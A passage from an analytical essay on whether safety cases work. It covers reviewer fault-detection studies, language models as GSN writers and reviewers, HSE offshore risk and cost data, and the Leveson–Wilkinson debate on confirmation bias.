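A more direct test would be to plant faults in a safety case and see how many of them reviewers notice. For example, researchers could make a requirement and a test report give different limits. Even this experiment would need to be fairly large, because if a reviewer found 12 of 20 planted faults, the true detection rate would still be uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

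Other studies address related questions. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, ran an experiment on whether the notation people use influences the structure of their safety argument. The result could help a team choose a notation, but would not show how many bad arguments a reviewer catches. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners about how they decide whether to trust a case, and found that they mostly use peer review, counter-arguments and checklists. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) draws on interviews with nine practitioners. Interviews can show which checks people use, but not how many faults those checks miss, because people can't report faults they never noticed.

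### Language models as writers and reviewers

Researchers have begun to test whether language models such as GPT-4 can write safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Correct notation is the easiest thing to check but probably the least important. An assessor also needs to know how often the model cites evidence that does not support its claims, and which hazards it leaves out.

A model's usefulness as a reviewer depends on both how often it misses faulty claims and how often it flags sound ones. Suppose a safety case contains 500 claims, ten of them faulty, and the model flags 80% of the faulty claims and 10% of the sound ones. It flags 57 claims, of which only eight are faulty. Checking 57 claims is much quicker than checking 500, but the model has missed two faulty claims, and nobody will find them if people read only the flagged ones. A team would do better to use the model as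 an extra reviewer and still have people read every claim about the worst hazards.

The same model should not both write and review a safety case. It might overlook a hazard twice for the same reason, much as Ariane 5's two guidance units both failed because they ran identical software.

### Whether accidents fall

HSE compared the risk figures in 13 offshore safety cases before and after planned improvements. The operators' figures implied about four deaths a year across the 13 installations before the improvements and 1.19 after them, a fall of about 70%.

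This was a prediction, not a count of deaths. The operators and their contractors calculated it while some of the work was still to be done. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction, and HSE's data imply a fall of a little over half at the other ten. The figure did not change at the installation with the highest individual risk, which normally had no crew.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from safety cases. Operators were already making changes because of Piper Alpha, the public inquiry and their own commercial plans. Of 21 companies in a survey for HSE, nine said that the safety case rules had directly influenced their safety management. Ten of the other 12 named the inquiry's report as the main influence. That report had recommended safety cases, so the companies could not fully separate the two influences.

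In a survey with 1,102 responses, 72% of workers said that requiring an accepted safety case made them more confident that somebody was managing or reducing the risks. But almost a quarter thought a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE to the company, so this confidence is weak evidence about the safety cases themselves.

Accident records cannot quickly show whether staged safety cases work, because disasters are rare. Suppose an industry has one every ten years on average. Even if nothing improves, it has a 37% chance of having none in the next ten years. It would need 30 years without a disaster to show, at 95% confidence, that the rate had fallen, and the record still would not show why. Minor injuries are more frequent, but they are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion.

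A later study for the Health and Safety Executive tried to compare one part of the system, independent verification of offshore equipment, with the certificates it replaced. The researchers could not get enough cost data or separate the effect of verification from other influences, so they interviewed people in the industry instead.

NASA sponsored some of the most direct work on whether the method works. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) described twelve uses of assurance cases in a range of fields and reviewed ways to evaluate them. Two years later, in *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), they examined the claims that people make for the method. Habli and colleagues list seven:

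- Assurance cases succeed where they are suitable.
- They are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone.
- They improve how organisations allocate responsibility.
- They organise information more effectively.
- They address modern problems of certification.
- They offer an efficient route to certification.
- They are a practical and robust way to show due diligence.

None of these claims is that safety cases reduce accidents. The first is also hard to disprove, because a supporter can explain any failure by saying the project was unsuitable. According to Habli and colleagues, the NASA work relied entirely on published literature and interviews, and the literature contained very little systematic research. They judge the overall evidence for the value of safety cases to be poor, but note that the same is true of most safety methods.

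### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Nancy Leveson's main criticism of safety cases is that they give people the wrong task. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011), she defines a safety case as an argument for why the system is safe, and making such an argument invites confirmation bias. For example, engineers asked to show that a car can detect stop signs in fog might collect 500 foggy images in which the detector works, whereas engineers asked to find out how it could fail would look for faded signs at dusk.

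MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a related danger, a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees spend their time writing elaborate safety arguments and little of it making the system safe. Haddon-Cave, who criticised the Nimrod's safety case in similar terms, proposed renaming safety cases "Risk Cases". The new name might remind engineers to look for danger, but they could be just as complacent when writing a risk case.

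A more practical reply is to make the search for danger part of the method. Hawkins does this by having engineers challenge each layer of the argument. Interviews by Diemert and colleagues suggest that practitioners already use counter-arguments to test their safety cases. But a team may record only the objections it can answer, so someone outside the team should write some of them.

Peter Wilkinson, who helped to develop the offshore regime as a regulator at HSE, puts more weight on outside challenge. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, he accepts that confirmation bias is a problem and says this is why Britain and Australia put so much emphasis on rigorous review by the regulator. He thinks Leveson pays too little attention to this review, and that most of her recommendations were already standard practice in mature regimes.

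A reviewer can still become biased by reading a persuasive argument. In a 2014 online discussion, Andrew Rae reported Leveson's suggestion that safety cases lead regulators to adopt the developer's mindset. Ladkin (2014), in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, asked why, in that case, the engineers who check civil aircraft "don't suffer from it in spades". The question is fair, because anyone who checks compliance also reads evidence that a company has chosen, but those engineers may be biased too. METR's criticisms of Anthropic show that outsiders do not always adopt the developer's view. Independence alone is not enough, however, since the Nimrod's adviser signed off work without reading the reports.

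The third reply is to start early, before the organisation commits to a design, but HSE's experience suggests that this is difficult. Operators had to submit a safety case for a new installation at the design stage, and HSE had received 13 by March 1995. It concluded that operators needed a better balance between detail and timing. A case with enough detail to review may arrive too late to change the design. Stage reviews can ease this problem, because each one needs only the detail relevant to the next decision.

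Leveson also claimed that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "experienced much higher accident rates". Wilkinson objects that she gave no source and that North Sea data do not support the claim. But the data he cites start in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case regime began, so they cannot show whether accidents rose or fell when it was introduced. Neither proves their point, although the burden of proof is on Leveson, who made the claim.

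Wilkinson is more convincing on the alternative, which is detailed rules. These also rest on an unproven assumption, that anyone who follows them will be safe. He thinks such rules can work for American nuclear submarines because one organisation runs a small number of similar designs. Offshore installations differ far more, and many companies run them. AI systems are probably more like offshore installations, since a rule written for a stop-sign detector would be little use for a model that recommends drug doses.

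### What safety cases cost

Researchers at Aberdeen University estimated for HSE that the offshore safety case rules had cost companies between £1.19 billion and £1.36 billion by the end of 1995, at that year's prices. The total includes repairs and new equipment as well as paperwork, so only part of it is the cost of writing safety cases. It leaves out some senior managers' time, which might add about £50 million.

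Before the evaluation, HSE's economists had forecast total costs of £1.55 billion to £2.4 billion over 15 years and benefits of £2.6 billion to £4.6 billion. The lowest forecast of benefits exceeded the highest forecast of costs, but only by £200 million. The forecast benefits also depended on large falls in accidents, and companies had measured few financial benefits by 1995.

Managers, especially in smaller companies, complained about bureaucracy. One manager had to prepare separate safety cases for installations with the same design. Reusing most of the first case could have saved much of that work, if somebody checked the differences in location, crew and use.

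Wilkinson quotes a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra that found similar views. The claim that the rules improved how companies identified and controlled hazards had good support, and some companies had never before examined their operations so systematically. Others questioned whether the benefits justified the cost, which in one or two cases reportedly threatened the whole operation.

The Carnegie Mellon interviews took much less work. Eleven people spent a total of 11 to 22 hours answering questions, not counting the researchers' own time. That is little time if it stops a company from building a tool that nobody wants, but an assessor of a safety-critical system would also have to examine the data, the tests and the model. Spending more money does not guarantee a better result, as the £400,000 Nimrod safety case showed.

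The money spent on safety cases might also have done more good elsewhere, so Habli and colleagues want to compare them with other ways of using the same effort. They sketch a study of aircraft software that compares three approaches: a safety case in GSN, a detailed hazard log, and the usual documents for DO-178C. Researchers would first measure the engineers' understanding of how software could contribute to hazards, then count safety incidents over five years of operation.

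Habli and colleagues suggest that a clearer and more rigorous safety argument might make very little difference for conventional wheel-brake software, because engineers already understand brakes well. They say it might reduce incidents with software that taxis an aircraft by itself, since a new technology gives engineers more assumptions to examine. They also warn that too much formal mathematics could make the argument harder for people to discuss and hide doubts that do not fit the notation.

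Few companies would pay to assure the same aircraft three times, so Habli and colleagues expect researchers to learn more from observing real projects. Researchers could record which faults each review found, what the team changed in response and how long the work took. Companies could start keeping these records at their next stage review.
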